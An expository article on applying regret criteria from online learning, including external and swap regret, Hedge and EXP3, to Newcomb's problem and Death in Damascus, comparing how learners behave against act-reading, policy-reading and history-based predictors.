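# Regret criteria from online learning applied to Newcomb's problem

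## Newcomb's problem as a repeated game, and what regret measures

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent ought to choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. A predictor who is usually right forecasts which of two options an agent will choose, and acts on that forecast before the agent chooses. Philosophers still disagree about which option is rational.

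Online learning theory, a branch of computer science, studies agents that choose repeatedly in an environment they do not know in advance. Researchers score such an agent by its *regret*, the gap between what it earned and what some alternative way of choosing would have earned. This score seems natural for Newcomb's problem, since both sides of the philosophical dispute agree that the agent wants as much money as possible. However, the regret depends on whether we assume that the predictor would have filled the boxes the same way if the agent had chosen differently.

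### Two boxes and two arguments

The agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in plain view and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone, which is *one-boxing*, or take both boxes, which is *two-boxing*. Some time earlier the predictor made a forecast. On a forecast of one-boxing the predictor put the million into the opaque box, and on a forecast of two-boxing the predictor left it empty. The agent knows these rules, knows that the predictor is reliable and cares only about the money. In thousands of dollars, the payoffs are:

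| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 1000 | 0 |
| Two-boxing | 1001 | 1 |

The case for two-boxing rests on dominance. One act dominates another if it pays more in every state of the world. Taking both boxes pays 1 more than taking one, whatever the opaque box holds, and the agent can no longer change the contents. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, supports this argument with an example in which a friend who helped to prepare the boxes has promised to signal the better choice. The friend will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, so the agent already knows what a fully informed adviser would recommend and doesn't need to wait for the signal.

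The case for one-boxing starts from the predictor's reliability. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, supposes that the opaque box is full with probability 0.9 if the agent takes one box and with probability 0.1 if it takes both. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1000 = 900, and two-boxing has 0.1 × 1001 + 0.9 × 1 = 101. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, writes R for the probability of a correct forecast, which is the same for both acts. The expected payoff is 1000R for one-boxing and 1 + 1000(1 − R) for two-boxing, so one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever R exceeds 0.5005, far below Huttegger's 0.9. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal defends two-boxing unless the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts, but he doubts Nozick's presumption and expects that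 many people would still take one box.

Each argument belongs to a general theory of choice. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. The act cannot influence the contents of the opaque box, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome, conditional on performing that act. Taking only the opaque box is evidence that it is full, so a follower of EDT takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005.

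CDT and EDT use the same payoffs but different probabilities. Let q be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. CDT uses q for both acts, so the expected payoff is 1000q for one-boxing and 1000q + 1 for two-boxing. EDT replaces q with the probability that the box is full given the act, which differs between the two acts.

### Rounds, states and feedback

Blum and Mansour describe the usual online learning protocol in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*. The learner plays T rounds and has the same N acts to choose from in each. It first assigns a probability to each act. The environment then chooses the state, which assigns a payoff to every act, and may know the learner's probabilities when it does so. Finally, the learner draws an act from those probabilities and receives its payoff. Blum and Mansour use losses instead of payoffs, which changes only the sign. Their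 example is a commuter who picks a route each morning before learning how congested the roads are. In Newcomb's problem, there are two acts and two states, the box full and the box empty, and the predictor is the environment.

What the learner finds out after each round varies. With *full information*, it learns what every act would have paid in the state that occurred. With *bandit feedback*, it sees only the payoff of the act it took. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who knows the rules can get full information from its own payoff. The four possible payoffs, 1000, 0, 1001 and 1, are all different, so any one of them reveals what the opaque box held and therefore what the other act would have paid against the same contents. The type of feedback still matters for a learner that does not know the rules and judges each act by the payoffs it has seen.

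Blum and Mansour motivate regret with a client who has bought a decision-making algorithm and complains that some simple alternative would have done better. Regret is the size of that complaint, measured as what the alternative (the benchmark) would have earned minus what the learner earned. The benchmark has to be simple because no learner can keep up with a benchmark that picks the best act in every round with hindsight. Suppose there are two acts, and in each round the environment gives a payoff of 1 to the act the learner is less likely to choose and 0 to the other. The learner then earns at most half a point per round on average, while perfect hindsight earns a full point.

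The theory therefore uses more modest benchmarks. *External regret* compares the learner with the best single act repeated in every round, and *swap regret* compares it with the best fixed rule for replacing each act it used with another. A *no-regret learner* is one whose average regret per round, of the relevant kind, tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. Its total regret may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds.

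### What the benchmark holds fixed

Even in a single round of Newcomb's problem, regret depends heavily on the benchmark. Suppose the predictor never errs, so a one-boxer finds the opaque box full and a two-boxer finds it empty. One can calculate the payoff of the other act by holding the box's contents fixed, or by letting the prediction change with the act, as it would for someone the predictor had foreseen acting differently.

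| | Earned | Best act, same contents | Regret | Best act, forecast changes too | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 1000 | 1001 | 1 | 1000 | 0 |
| Two-boxing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1000 | 999 |

If regret is calculated with the contents of the boxes held fixed, a one-boxer who receives a million has positive regret and a two-boxer who receives a thousand has none. If the forecast changes with the act, the two-boxer's regret is 999,000 and the one-boxer's is zero. Each agent's earnings are the same in both calculations.

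The question of which comparison is right is close to the original dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* takes up the objection that a perfectly reliable predictor reduces the choice to a million or a thousand. The causal theorist replies that the one-boxer, though certain of the million, still would have done better by taking both boxes. With the contents held fixed, that is a regret of 1. The reply relies on a view about conditionals that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972. Because the act does not cause the forecast, Stalnaker gave the sentence "if the agent were to take both boxes, the predictor would have forecast one-boxing" the same probability as the plain statement that the predictor forecast one-boxing. Anyone who accepts this will object that the regret of 999 describes what happens to a different sort of agent, and that the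 agent facing the empty box could not have had the million.

A defender of one-boxing can grant that the act does not cause the forecast and still insist on comparing what one-boxers and two-boxers earn. One-boxers predictably leave with more, which is the core of the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. A score that shows no failure for the agent who earned 1 leaves out this difference, which is what the defender cares about. Regret does not settle the dispute, because computing it requires first choosing a benchmark.

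### Three kinds of predictor

Newcomb's problem does not specify what the predictor knows, and this makes a large difference for a learner that randomises or plays repeatedly.

An *act-reading predictor* makes a forecast that tracks the act taken in the round. Philosophers usually have this predictor in mind when they stipulate an accuracy of, say, 90 per cent for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. If the agent decides by tossing a coin, the predictor would have to foresee the toss. Nozick avoided this problem by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to randomise, a restriction that Neal finds unmotivated.

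The act-reading predictor also breaks the protocol of Blum and Mansour, in which the environment may know the learner's probabilities but not the action drawn from them. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example that shows why it matters whether the payoffs can depend on the action. An agent chooses between a sure 1/2 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's program picks the sure 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Whichever it picks, the other option would have paid 1/2 more with the payoffs held fixed, so learning cannot remove the regret. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can avoid this regret by two-boxing, which looks best afterwards whatever the opaque box held.

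A *policy-reading predictor* knows the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each act, but not which act it will choose. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues model this by setting the probability that the opaque box is full equal to the agent's probability of one-boxing. They consider this version more realistic for artificial agents, which can at least act pseudo-randomly, while someone with their source code can work out the probabilities. They also give the example of human drivers who have learned that self-driving cars are timid and cut in front of them. These drivers respond to the cars' general style rather than to what a particular car is about to do.

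With the payoffs used here, an agent that one-boxes with probability p earns an average of 1000p from the opaque box and 1 − p from the transparent one, so its expected earnings are 1 + 999p. With the contents held fixed, taking both boxes would have earned it 1 more each time it one-boxed, so its expected regret is p. Both increase with p, so the policy that earns the most, p = 1, also has the most regret. Oesterheld and colleagues obtain the same result in a rescaled version of the problem. They acknowledge that decision theorists disagree about which choice is rational, but they find it undesirable for a criterion of rationality to require the agent to minimise its earnings in this problem.

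This predictor can be quite inaccurate about individual acts. Its forecast matches the act with probability p² + (1 − p)², which falls to one half for an agent that tosses a fair coin. An agent that knows its own p learns nothing more about the box from seeing which act it drew, so the evidence EDT relies on now comes from the choice of p rather than the act. Neal, describing a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, notes that EDT then favours p = 1 and CDT favours p = 0, so the two theories still disagree about which policy to choose.

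A *history-based predictor* forecasts the agent's next act from its past acts. The simplest one predicts that the agent will repeat its previous act. Such a predictor needs only a record of play, not a brain scan or source code, but the game must last more than one round.

### One round or many

The guarantees of online learning concern averages over long runs, while the agent in Newcomb's problem chooses once. The predictor has a record with many earlier people, but the agent learns from it only how accurate the predictor is. If the same agent plays repeatedly against the predictor who expects a repeat of the last act, two-boxing gains 1 in the current round but loses 1000 in the next, because the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. Each act then causally influences a later forecast, so a follower of CDT who wants the largest total will take one box in every round except the last, and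 no causal theorist disputes this reasoning.

Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, uses this change to try to reconcile one-boxers and two-boxers. David Lewis had shown that one can model Newcomb's problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. One-boxing corresponds to cooperating. Schmidt-Petri concludes from the theory of these games that an agent should take both boxes in a single encounter and one box if the encounters go on indefinitely, and that each camp has the right answer to a different problem. This is a plausible account of why both intuitions are attractive. But it gives little support to EDT, because the agent in the long game takes one box for its effect on later boxes, and committed one-boxers claim that taking one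 box is right even when there are no later boxes.

Neal's definition of a genuine Newcomb problem excludes repeated play. It requires that only the money from a single episode matter, so that nobody has a motive to influence a future forecast, and Neal thinks this probably means that nobody may play twice. Mackie (1977) considered repeated play in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* but, by Neal's account, regarded it as outside the spirit of the problem. Leslie (1991), however, describes a chooser who has already faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often deciding as randomly as possible at the last moment. If the predictor has mostly been right about this very agent, the agent can hardly suppose itself to be an exception, as it might if the record covered only strangers.

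A repeated version can stay true to the original in two ways. One is for the agent to care only about the present round. Oesterheld and colleagues study such learners, which seek the highest reward in the current decision regardless of its later consequences. For them, even a history-based predictor has already made its prediction, so the dominance argument still applies.

The evidential argument may still fail. Neal discusses a story in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes. She can infer that the opaque box is empty before she decides, so her decision gives her no further evidence about it. An agent who remembers its past acts and knows how the predictor uses them is in the same position, so a follower of EDT would also take both boxes. The theories conflict only if the agent cannot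 work out the prediction in advance.

Alternatively, the predictor can ignore past play and examine the agent afresh in each round. Today's act can still affect tomorrow's box by changing the learner. Under bandit feedback, the act determines which payoff the learner sees, and that payoff shifts the learner's probabilities, which a policy-reading predictor then reads in the next round. A learner can therefore influence later forecasts in a way that an agent with fixed habits can't, though this matters to the learner only if it cares about later rounds.

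## External and swap regret when the box contents are held fixed

External regret and swap regret both hold the observed sequence of full and empty boxes fixed, regardless of how the predictor produced it. They therefore leave out any effect the learner's choices have on whether later boxes are full.

### The formulas

Let pₜ(a) be the probability with which the learner chooses act a in round t, and uₜ(a) what act a pays in the state that occurred. Over the whole run, replacing every use of act a with act b would have gained

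G(a→b) = Σₜ pₜ(a) × [uₜ(b) − uₜ(a)].

Replacing an act with itself gains nothing, so G(a→a) = 0. The definitions that Blum and Mansour give in terms of losses then become:

- External regret = max over b of Σₐ G(a→b). The same act b replaces everything the learner did.
- Internal regret = max over a and b of G(a→b). One act replaces one other, and the rest of the play stays as it was.
- Swap regret = Σₐ max over b of G(a→b). Each act gets its own best replacement.

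Setting pₜ(a) to 1 for the act taken in round t and 0 for the others scores the acts taken instead of the probabilities.

Blum and Mansour illustrate internal regret with an investor who should have bought Microsoft every time he bought IBM. Swap regret allows several such corrections at once, so it is never smaller than internal or external regret, and with N acts it is at most N times the internal regret. External regret can be negative, because a learner that switches acts at the right moments may do better than any one act used throughout. Swap regret evaluates each act only over the rounds in which the learner used it. This makes it the counterpart of ratifiability, the philosophers' condition that a choice still looks best once one is sure of making it.

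### Repeated Newcomb

In Newcomb's problem the three quantities coincide. Let K be the number of rounds in which the learner takes one box or, for a learner that randomises, the sum of its probabilities of doing so. Since two-boxing pays 1 more in either state,

G(one-boxing→two-boxing) = K × 1 = K, and G(two-boxing→one-boxing) = −(T − K).

The best single act in hindsight is two-boxing, which would have earned K more, so external regret is K. The best single swap replaces one-boxing with two-boxing, so internal regret is also K. Swap regret allows a replacement for each act, but replacing two-boxing gains nothing, so swap regret is K as well.

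A no-regret learner of any of these kinds must therefore take one box in a vanishing share of rounds. The proof assumes nothing about the predictor, who may be perfect, inaccurate or absent. The result is a special case of Blum and Mansour's theorem about acts that are worse than some other act by at least ε in every state. Over T rounds, a learner with swap regret R gives such acts an average probability of at most R/(εT), and here ε is 1. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that regret learners likewise end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

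Regret equals the amount in the transparent box times the number of one-boxing rounds, so it does not depend on the amount in the opaque box. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a variant in which both acts pay the same in every state, though the payoff rises with the probability of choosing the first act. With the figures used here, this amounts to emptying the transparent box. Every learner then has zero regret, even though one that always takes one box earns 1000 a round from a predictor who foresees this, while one that always takes both earns nothing.

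### How Hedge works

The theorem establishes where a no-regret learner must end up, but not how long it takes. For that we need a specific algorithm, and the standard one is Hedge, also called multiplicative weights or exponential weights. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) introduced it with the story of a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let his friends bet for him. He divides his money among them according to how well each has done so far, hoping to finish the season nearly as well off as if he had given everything to the luckiest friend from the start.

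With payoffs in place of losses, Hedge runs as follows:

1. Give every act a weight of 1.
2. Choose each act with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight.
3. After the round, work out what every act would have paid in the state that occurred.
4. Multiply each act's weight by e^(η × its payoff), where η is a positive number called the step size, and return to step 2.

Step 3 requires full information, so a learner with bandit feedback needs a different algorithm. Freund and Schapire allow the environment to choose the losses after seeing the learner's probabilities, so their analysis covers a predictor that reads the learner's policy.

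The proof of Hedge's guarantee follows the total weight W, which starts at N. In each round W grows by the factor Σₐ pₜ(a)e^(ηuₜ(a)). A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, limits the logarithm of this factor to η times the learner's expected payoff in that round plus η²h²/8, where h is the range of the payoffs. Adding up the rounds gives

ln W ≤ ln N + η × (learner's total) + η²Th²/8.

On the other side, W is at least as large as the weight of the best single act, so ln W ≥ η × (best act's total). Putting the two together and dividing by η,

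external regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηTh²/8.

Increasing the step size shrinks the first term, because the learner leaves its initial even split sooner, but enlarges the second, because the learner overreacts to single rounds. The two terms are equal at η = √(8 ln N / T)/h, where the bound is h√((T/2) ln N). Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning and Games*, prove this for losses between 0 and 1 and show that no better constant is possible in general. So regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, and average regret tends to zero.

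### A million rounds of Newcomb

Suppose the learner plays T = 1,000,000 rounds and knows in advance only that payoffs range over about 1000. The recommended step size is η = √(8 ln 2 / T)/1000, or roughly 0.00000235. Two-boxing pays 1 more in every round, so after t rounds its weight is e^(ηt) times that of one-boxing, whatever the boxes held. The probability of one-boxing, p = 1/(1 + e^(ηt)), therefore falls very slowly. The last column gives 1 + 999p, the expected payoff in the next round against a predictor that reads the learner's policy.

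| Rounds played | Probability of one-boxing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 500.5 |
| 250,000 | 36% | 358 |
| 500,000 | 24% | 236 |
| 750,000 | 15% | 147 |
| 1,000,000 | 9% | 88 |

Summing the probabilities over the run gives K ≈ [ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−ηT))]/η ≈ 256,000. So the learner takes one box in about 26% of the rounds, and its regret is about 256,000, well below the guaranteed limit of about 589,000. Its average payoff is 1 + 999 × 0.256, or about 257 a round. The learner's regret and payoff per round both shrink as the run goes on, because it takes one box less often.

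The guarantee is weak over short runs. An agent that takes one box in every round has a regret of exactly T, and the bound 1000√((T/2) ln 2) exceeds T until T reaches roughly 347,000, so in any shorter game constant one-boxing satisfies the same bound as Hedge. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives a cruder bound on average regret, 2h√((ln N)/T), which with h = 1000 rules out constant one-boxing only after about 2.8 million rounds.

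The step size also depends on T, which the learner may not know. The usual remedy is to guess a horizon and restart with one twice as long each time it runs out. According to lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science (2015), this "doubling trick" multiplies the bound by √2/(√2 − 1), about 3.4, so average regret still tends to zero.

A learner that knows the rules can achieve far lower regret. Hoeffding's lemma depends only on the spread between the payoffs within one round, which is 1 in Newcomb's problem, even though payoffs across rounds run from 0 to 1001. With h = 1, the step size is a thousand times larger, and Hedge takes one box only about 295 times in a million rounds. The rule that Blum and Mansour call Greedy is even simpler: it always picks the act with the best total so far. Greedy has poor guarantees in general, but here two-boxing takes the lead after one round and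 keeps it.

| Learner, over a million rounds | Regret | Average payoff against a policy-reading predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Constant one-boxing | 1,000,000 | 1000 |
| Hedge with h = 1000 | about 256,000 | about 257 |
| Hedge with h = 1 | about 295 | about 1.29 |
| Greedy, starting with one box | 1 | about 1.001 |

Against this predictor, the first version of Hedge earned almost all of its money because it learned slowly. The causal theorist can reply, as in the single round, that each learner would have earned more from the boxes it faced by taking both every time.

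### Death in Damascus

The three kinds of regret differ once no act is best in every state. A well-known example is Death in Damascus, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. A man must go to Damascus or Aleppo. Death has predicted which city he will choose and is waiting there. Suppose escaping is worth 10, meeting Death is worth 0, and the man can play again after losing a round.

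If the man alternates between the cities and Death forecasts every move correctly, the man earns nothing. Death can make these forecasts from a record of his travels alone. Had the man stayed in Damascus throughout, with Death's movements unchanged, he would have escaped in the half of the rounds that Death spent in Aleppo, so his external regret is 5 a round. His internal regret is also 5 a round, since replacing only his trips to Damascus with trips to Aleppo would have saved him in half of the rounds. His swap regret is 10 a round, because going to the other city each time would have saved him in every round.

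This gap is the largest possible with two acts. Let x and y be the gains from replacing each act with the other. External regret is the larger of x and y, and swap regret is the sum of whichever are positive, so positive external regret is always at least half of swap regret. If average external regret tends to zero or stays negative, average swap regret must therefore tend to zero too. The two regrets differ in size in Death in Damascus, but a learner that eliminates one will also eliminate the other.

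Low external regret is enough to keep a learner away from dominated acts in Newcomb's problem, which has only two acts, but it is not enough in general. Suppose Death in Damascus has a third act, a toll road to Damascus that costs 1 and makes no other difference, and suppose Death is always in the city the man did not choose. If he alternates between Aleppo and the toll road, he earns 10 and 9 in turn, averaging 9.5. Staying in one city would have earned an average of at most 5, so his external regret is −4.5 a round. His swap regret is 0.5 a round, because taking the free road instead of the toll road would have saved him 1 every other round. Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits*, mention known cases in which every player uses a strictly dominated act in every round and still has negative external regret. Blum and Mansour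 note, however, that Hedge-type algorithms do avoid dominated acts.

Death in Damascus also shows why no-regret learners randomise. Blum and Mansour prove that for any deterministic learner with N acts, there is a sequence of states in which it loses every round while some single act loses in at most 1/N of the rounds. Death can produce such a sequence if he knows the man's algorithm. If the man tosses a fair coin and Death can read only his probabilities, the man escapes half the time, and neither city would have done better on average. If Death can foresee the result of the toss, he finds the man every time, leaving him with an expected external regret of 5 and a swap regret of 10 per round.

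Hedge's guarantee is useful against a policy-reading Death. One of the two cities is safe in every round, so the better city would have earned at least 50,000 over 10,000 rounds. With a payoff range of 10, Hedge's regret is at most about 589, so it must earn an average of at least 4.94 a round, whatever Death does. The same theorem guarantees almost nothing in Newcomb's problem, because the best single act may itself earn very little. If the predictor leaves the opaque box empty in every round, the best act is two-boxing, which earns only 1 a round.

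### From external to swap regret

When there are more than two acts, a learner that wants low swap regret needs more than low external regret. Blum and Mansour found a general way of converting one into the other. For N acts, it runs N copies of an algorithm with low external regret, one for each act. Copy i learns what the learner should do in place of act i. Each round goes as follows:

1. Every copy i proposes a probability qᵢ(j) for each act j.
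2. The learner finds probabilities p that these proposals leave unchanged, so that p(j) = Σᵢ p(i)qᵢ(j) for every act j.
3. It draws its act from p and then learns the payoffs u(j) of all acts.
4. It passes the payoffs to the copies, scaled by how much it relied on each act. Copy i receives p(i)u(j) as the payoff of act j.

In Death in Damascus there would be a Damascus copy and an Aleppo copy. Suppose the Damascus copy proposes going to Aleppo with probability 0.6, and the Aleppo copy proposes going to Damascus with probability 0.3. The learner then goes to Damascus with probability 1/3 and to Aleppo with probability 2/3. The proposals would move 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2 of the probability from Damascus to Aleppo and 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.2 back, so the probabilities stay the same. This makes p a stationary distribution of a Markov chain. Such a distribution always exists and is easy to compute.

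The proof depends on p agreeing with the proposals, because the payoffs of all the copies then add up to exactly what the learner earned. Each copy has external regret of at most R on the payoffs it received, so no fixed replacement for act i would have gained more than R. Summing over the N copies, no rule that gives each act its own replacement would have gained more than NR. The scaling in step 4 gives a sharper bound because the copies share each round's payoffs instead of each receiving the full amount. With payoffs between 0 and 1, this reduces swap regret to the order of √(NT log N).

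In Newcomb's problem the construction changes little, because both copies learn to propose two-boxing and the learner follows them. With many acts, the construction takes far more rounds than Hedge. Leaving out constants, Hedge brings average external regret down to ε in (log N)/ε² rounds, where N is the number of acts, while the construction needs (N log N)/ε² rounds to bring average swap regret down to ε. With a million acts and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,400 rounds for Hedge and 1.4 billion for the construction.

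### Bounds since 2023

Blum and Mansour had asked whether anyone could close this gap. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023), in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, and Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, independently found nearly the same answer. Both start from the fact that a learner that never changes its probabilities has no more swap regret than external regret. All its acts face the same mix of states, so the same replacement is best for every act. Such a learner cannot adapt, so the algorithm averages over several learners, some of which update often and others only after long stretches of play.

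In Dagan and colleagues' version, if an ordinary algorithm reaches an average external regret of ε in M rounds, the new one reaches a swap regret of at most ε + 1/d in M^d rounds, for any whole number d. The number of acts matters only through M, which grows with the logarithm of that number. For a million acts, again without constants, a swap regret of 3/4 takes about 49,000 rounds instead of 25 million. But because d is an exponent, the number of rounds grows very quickly as the target regret shrinks. With ε = 1/10 and d = 10, a swap regret of 1/5 takes more than 10³¹ rounds, while the older method would need about 345 million. Both groups proved lower bounds showing that, without further structure, the number of rounds must grow either roughly in proportion to the number of acts or exponentially in a power of 1/ε.

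The argument about unchanging probabilities also assumes that the state does not depend on which act the learner draws. The man who tosses a coin against an act-reading Death never changes his probabilities, yet his swap regret is twice his external regret. Death is in Damascus whenever the man goes to Damascus and in Aleppo whenever the man goes to Aleppo, so the mix of states differs between his two acts.

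Later work gets better rates by using structure among the acts. Fishelson, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration*, study games in which each act corresponds to a point in d-dimensional space and payoffs are linear in that point. They obtain swap regret of order T^((d+1)/(d+3)), up to logarithmic factors, however many acts there are. They also ask whether a learner choosing a number between 0 and 1 under convex losses can improve on the known rate of T^(2/3). Hu, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses*, show that it can, giving an algorithm with swap regret of order √T log T, which is optimal apart from the logarithm.

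One could also describe Newcomb's problem this way, by treating the probability x of one-boxing as the act. For given box contents, the expected payoff is the content of the opaque box plus 1 − x, which is linear in x. The best replacement for every x is then 0, so swap regret is the sum of the probabilities x over all rounds, as before. Hu and colleagues point out that a learner facing linear losses can run an ordinary swap-regret algorithm on the two endpoints, which here are one-boxing and two-boxing.

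Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability*, study *linear swap regret*, which is measured only against replacement rules that are linear up to a constant shift. For a learner choosing points in d dimensions over T rounds, they reduce the regret of efficient algorithms from the order of d⁴√T to d√T and prove that no algorithm can do better in general.

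Kontogiannis and colleagues keep all replacement rules but give the learner less feedback. In each round, their learner picks a combination of items, such as the streets that make up a route, and sees only the total payoff of that combination. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of items in each, but their regret bound depends on it only through logarithms. The drawback is again slow learning, with average swap regret falling only about as fast as 1/log T.

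## Learning only from the payoffs received

Hedge needs to know after each round what both acts would have paid. In Newcomb's problem this leads to two-boxing, since the learner credits two-boxing with 1 more than one-boxing whatever the opaque box held. A learner that doesn't know the rules cannot make this comparison. It sees 1000 or 0 after taking one box and 1001 or 1 after taking both, and has to judge each act by the payoffs it received from that act. Which act it settles on depends on what the predictor bases its prediction on.

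### The EXP3 estimate

The standard algorithm for bandit feedback is EXP3. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) introduced it in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* for a gambler choosing among slot machines, without assuming anything about the machines' statistics. EXP3 is Hedge with estimates in place of the payoffs the learner cannot see. The estimate for the act taken is the payoff received divided by the probability of choosing that act, and the estimate for every other act is 0.

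The division makes up for how seldom the learner tries an act. Suppose it takes one box with probability 0.2 and the box is full. One time in five it receives 1000 and records 1000/0.2 = 5000, and otherwise it records 0 for one-boxing, so the average record is 1000. In general, if an act has probability p and payoff u, the average estimate is

p × (u/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = u.

This calculation assumes that u is the same whichever act the learner draws.

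*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) proves a regret bound for a version that uses losses between 0 and 1. With N acts, T rounds and a step size of √(2 ln N / (TN)), the regret is at most √(2TN ln N). For two acts, this is about 2.8 times Hedge's bound. If the loss in Newcomb's problem is the shortfall from 1001, the bound is about 1,667√T.

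### Against an act-reading predictor

If the predictor forecasts each act correctly with probability q, the opaque box is full in a fraction q of the rounds in which the learner takes one box and 1 − q of the rounds in which it takes both. EXP3's average estimate is p × (1000q/p) = 1000q for one-boxing and, by the same cancellation, 1 + 1000(1 − q) for two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher average when q exceeds 0.5005. EDT switches to one-boxing at the same accuracy, because it maximises expected payoff conditional on the act taken, and EXP3's average estimate of an act equals that conditional expectation.

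At an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing pays 900 on average and two-boxing pays 101. In a run of a million rounds with the recommended step size, this gap raises the probability of one-boxing from 50% to 99% in about 7,000 rounds. Hedge, which faces the same predictor but knows what both acts would have paid, shifts toward two-boxing instead and eventually earns about 101 a round.

EXP3's regret guarantee fails here. Over ten million rounds, the learner takes one box almost every time, so its external regret with the contents held fixed is close to 10 million, above the bound of about 5.3 million. This does not contradict the theorem, because its proof assumes that payoffs do not depend on the act drawn in the same round.

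Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, found the same pattern in simulations of an underwater robot deciding whether to repair a leaking oil well. Leaving the leak alone was better by 1000 in either state, but repairing had the higher expected payoff if the forecast was right more than 75% of the time. Two learners that kept a running value for each act played 10,000 rounds in each of 50 runs. Both learned to repair when accuracy was high and to leave the leak when it was low. Near 75%, one of them chose more or less at random. The result is unsurprising, since Meyer and colleagues fixed the accuracy in advance and treated each act as a slot machine with its own average payoff.

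### Against a policy-reading predictor

If the learner one-boxes with probability p, a policy-reading predictor fills the box with probability p, whichever act the learner then draws. One-boxing therefore pays 1000p on average, and two-boxing pays 1000p + 1. The EXP3 estimates are again accurate, and two-boxing still pays 1 more.

A learner needs many rounds to find this edge. At p = 1/2, the difference between the two estimates in a single round has a standard deviation of about 1,415. If p stayed at 1/2, the accumulated edge would take about two million rounds to equal one standard deviation of the accumulated noise, and eight million to equal two. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's lower bound gives a similar figure. With N slot machines, a learner needs about N/ε² rounds to tell reliably which one wins more often by a margin ε. For two acts and an edge of one part in a thousand, N/ε² is two million.

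A single run of EXP3 over a million rounds can therefore end up favouring either one-boxing or two-boxing. If the noise is treated as constant, the learner's final probability of one-boxing is about 30% in a typical run, but one standard deviation of luck in either direction takes it to 59% or 12%. A learner that drifts towards one-boxing also wins more money, because it finds more full boxes.

In the long run the learner two-boxes in most rounds. The guarantee holds even if the environment reacts to the learner's past acts, but it then covers only *pseudo-regret*, which compares the learner's expected earnings with the highest expected total of any single act. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi warn that pseudo-regret has no natural interpretation when the environment reacts to the learner. This doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is the best act in every possible sequence, so pseudo-regret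 and expected regret both equal the expected number of one-boxing rounds. The bound is larger than the total number of rounds, T, until T reaches about 2.8 million. It limits expected one-boxing to about 17% of rounds over 100 million rounds, and to about 5% over a billion.

The slowness comes from Nozick's amounts. In the version Bell and colleagues use, the opaque box holds 10 and the transparent box 5. The edge is then as large as the standard deviation of either act's payoff at p = 1/2, and a few dozen rounds are enough to detect it.

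### A fixed state or a function of the act

These results use two models of the same game. In the state model, the box is either full or empty each round, and the payoff table includes what the act not taken would have paid. In the lever model, each act is a lever with its own average payoff, which is 900 for one-boxing and 101 for two-boxing at an accuracy of 0.9, and there is no entry for what the other act would have paid against the same box. The regret per round is 1 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing in the state model, and 0 for one-boxing and 799 for two-boxing in the lever model.

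The lever model suits a predictor who reads the act, but not one who reads the policy. Bell and colleagues point out that a predictor who forecasts the act with a fixed accuracy gives an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. In that model, rewards depend only on the current situation and the act. It no longer fits when the predictor reads the policy, because the average payoff of each lever then changes with the probability of pulling it.

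A causal theorist will object that the lever model treats a correlation as an effect, because it assigns 900 to one-boxing as if taking one box helped to fill the opaque box. A randomised experiment usually separates correlation from effect, and a learner that draws its acts at random is running one. Against a policy-reading predictor, the experiment reveals that two-boxing causes a gain of 1. An act-reading predictor foresees the draw, so the correlation survives randomisation, and the learner can never find out through play what two-boxing would have paid in a round when it took one box.

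The lever model is therefore a reasonable choice for a learner that knows only its payoffs, because nothing in the learner's data supports the alternative. The agent in Newcomb's problem also knows that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. A causal theorist can say that EXP3 does well against an act-reading predictor only because it ignores this fact.

### Repeating what has worked

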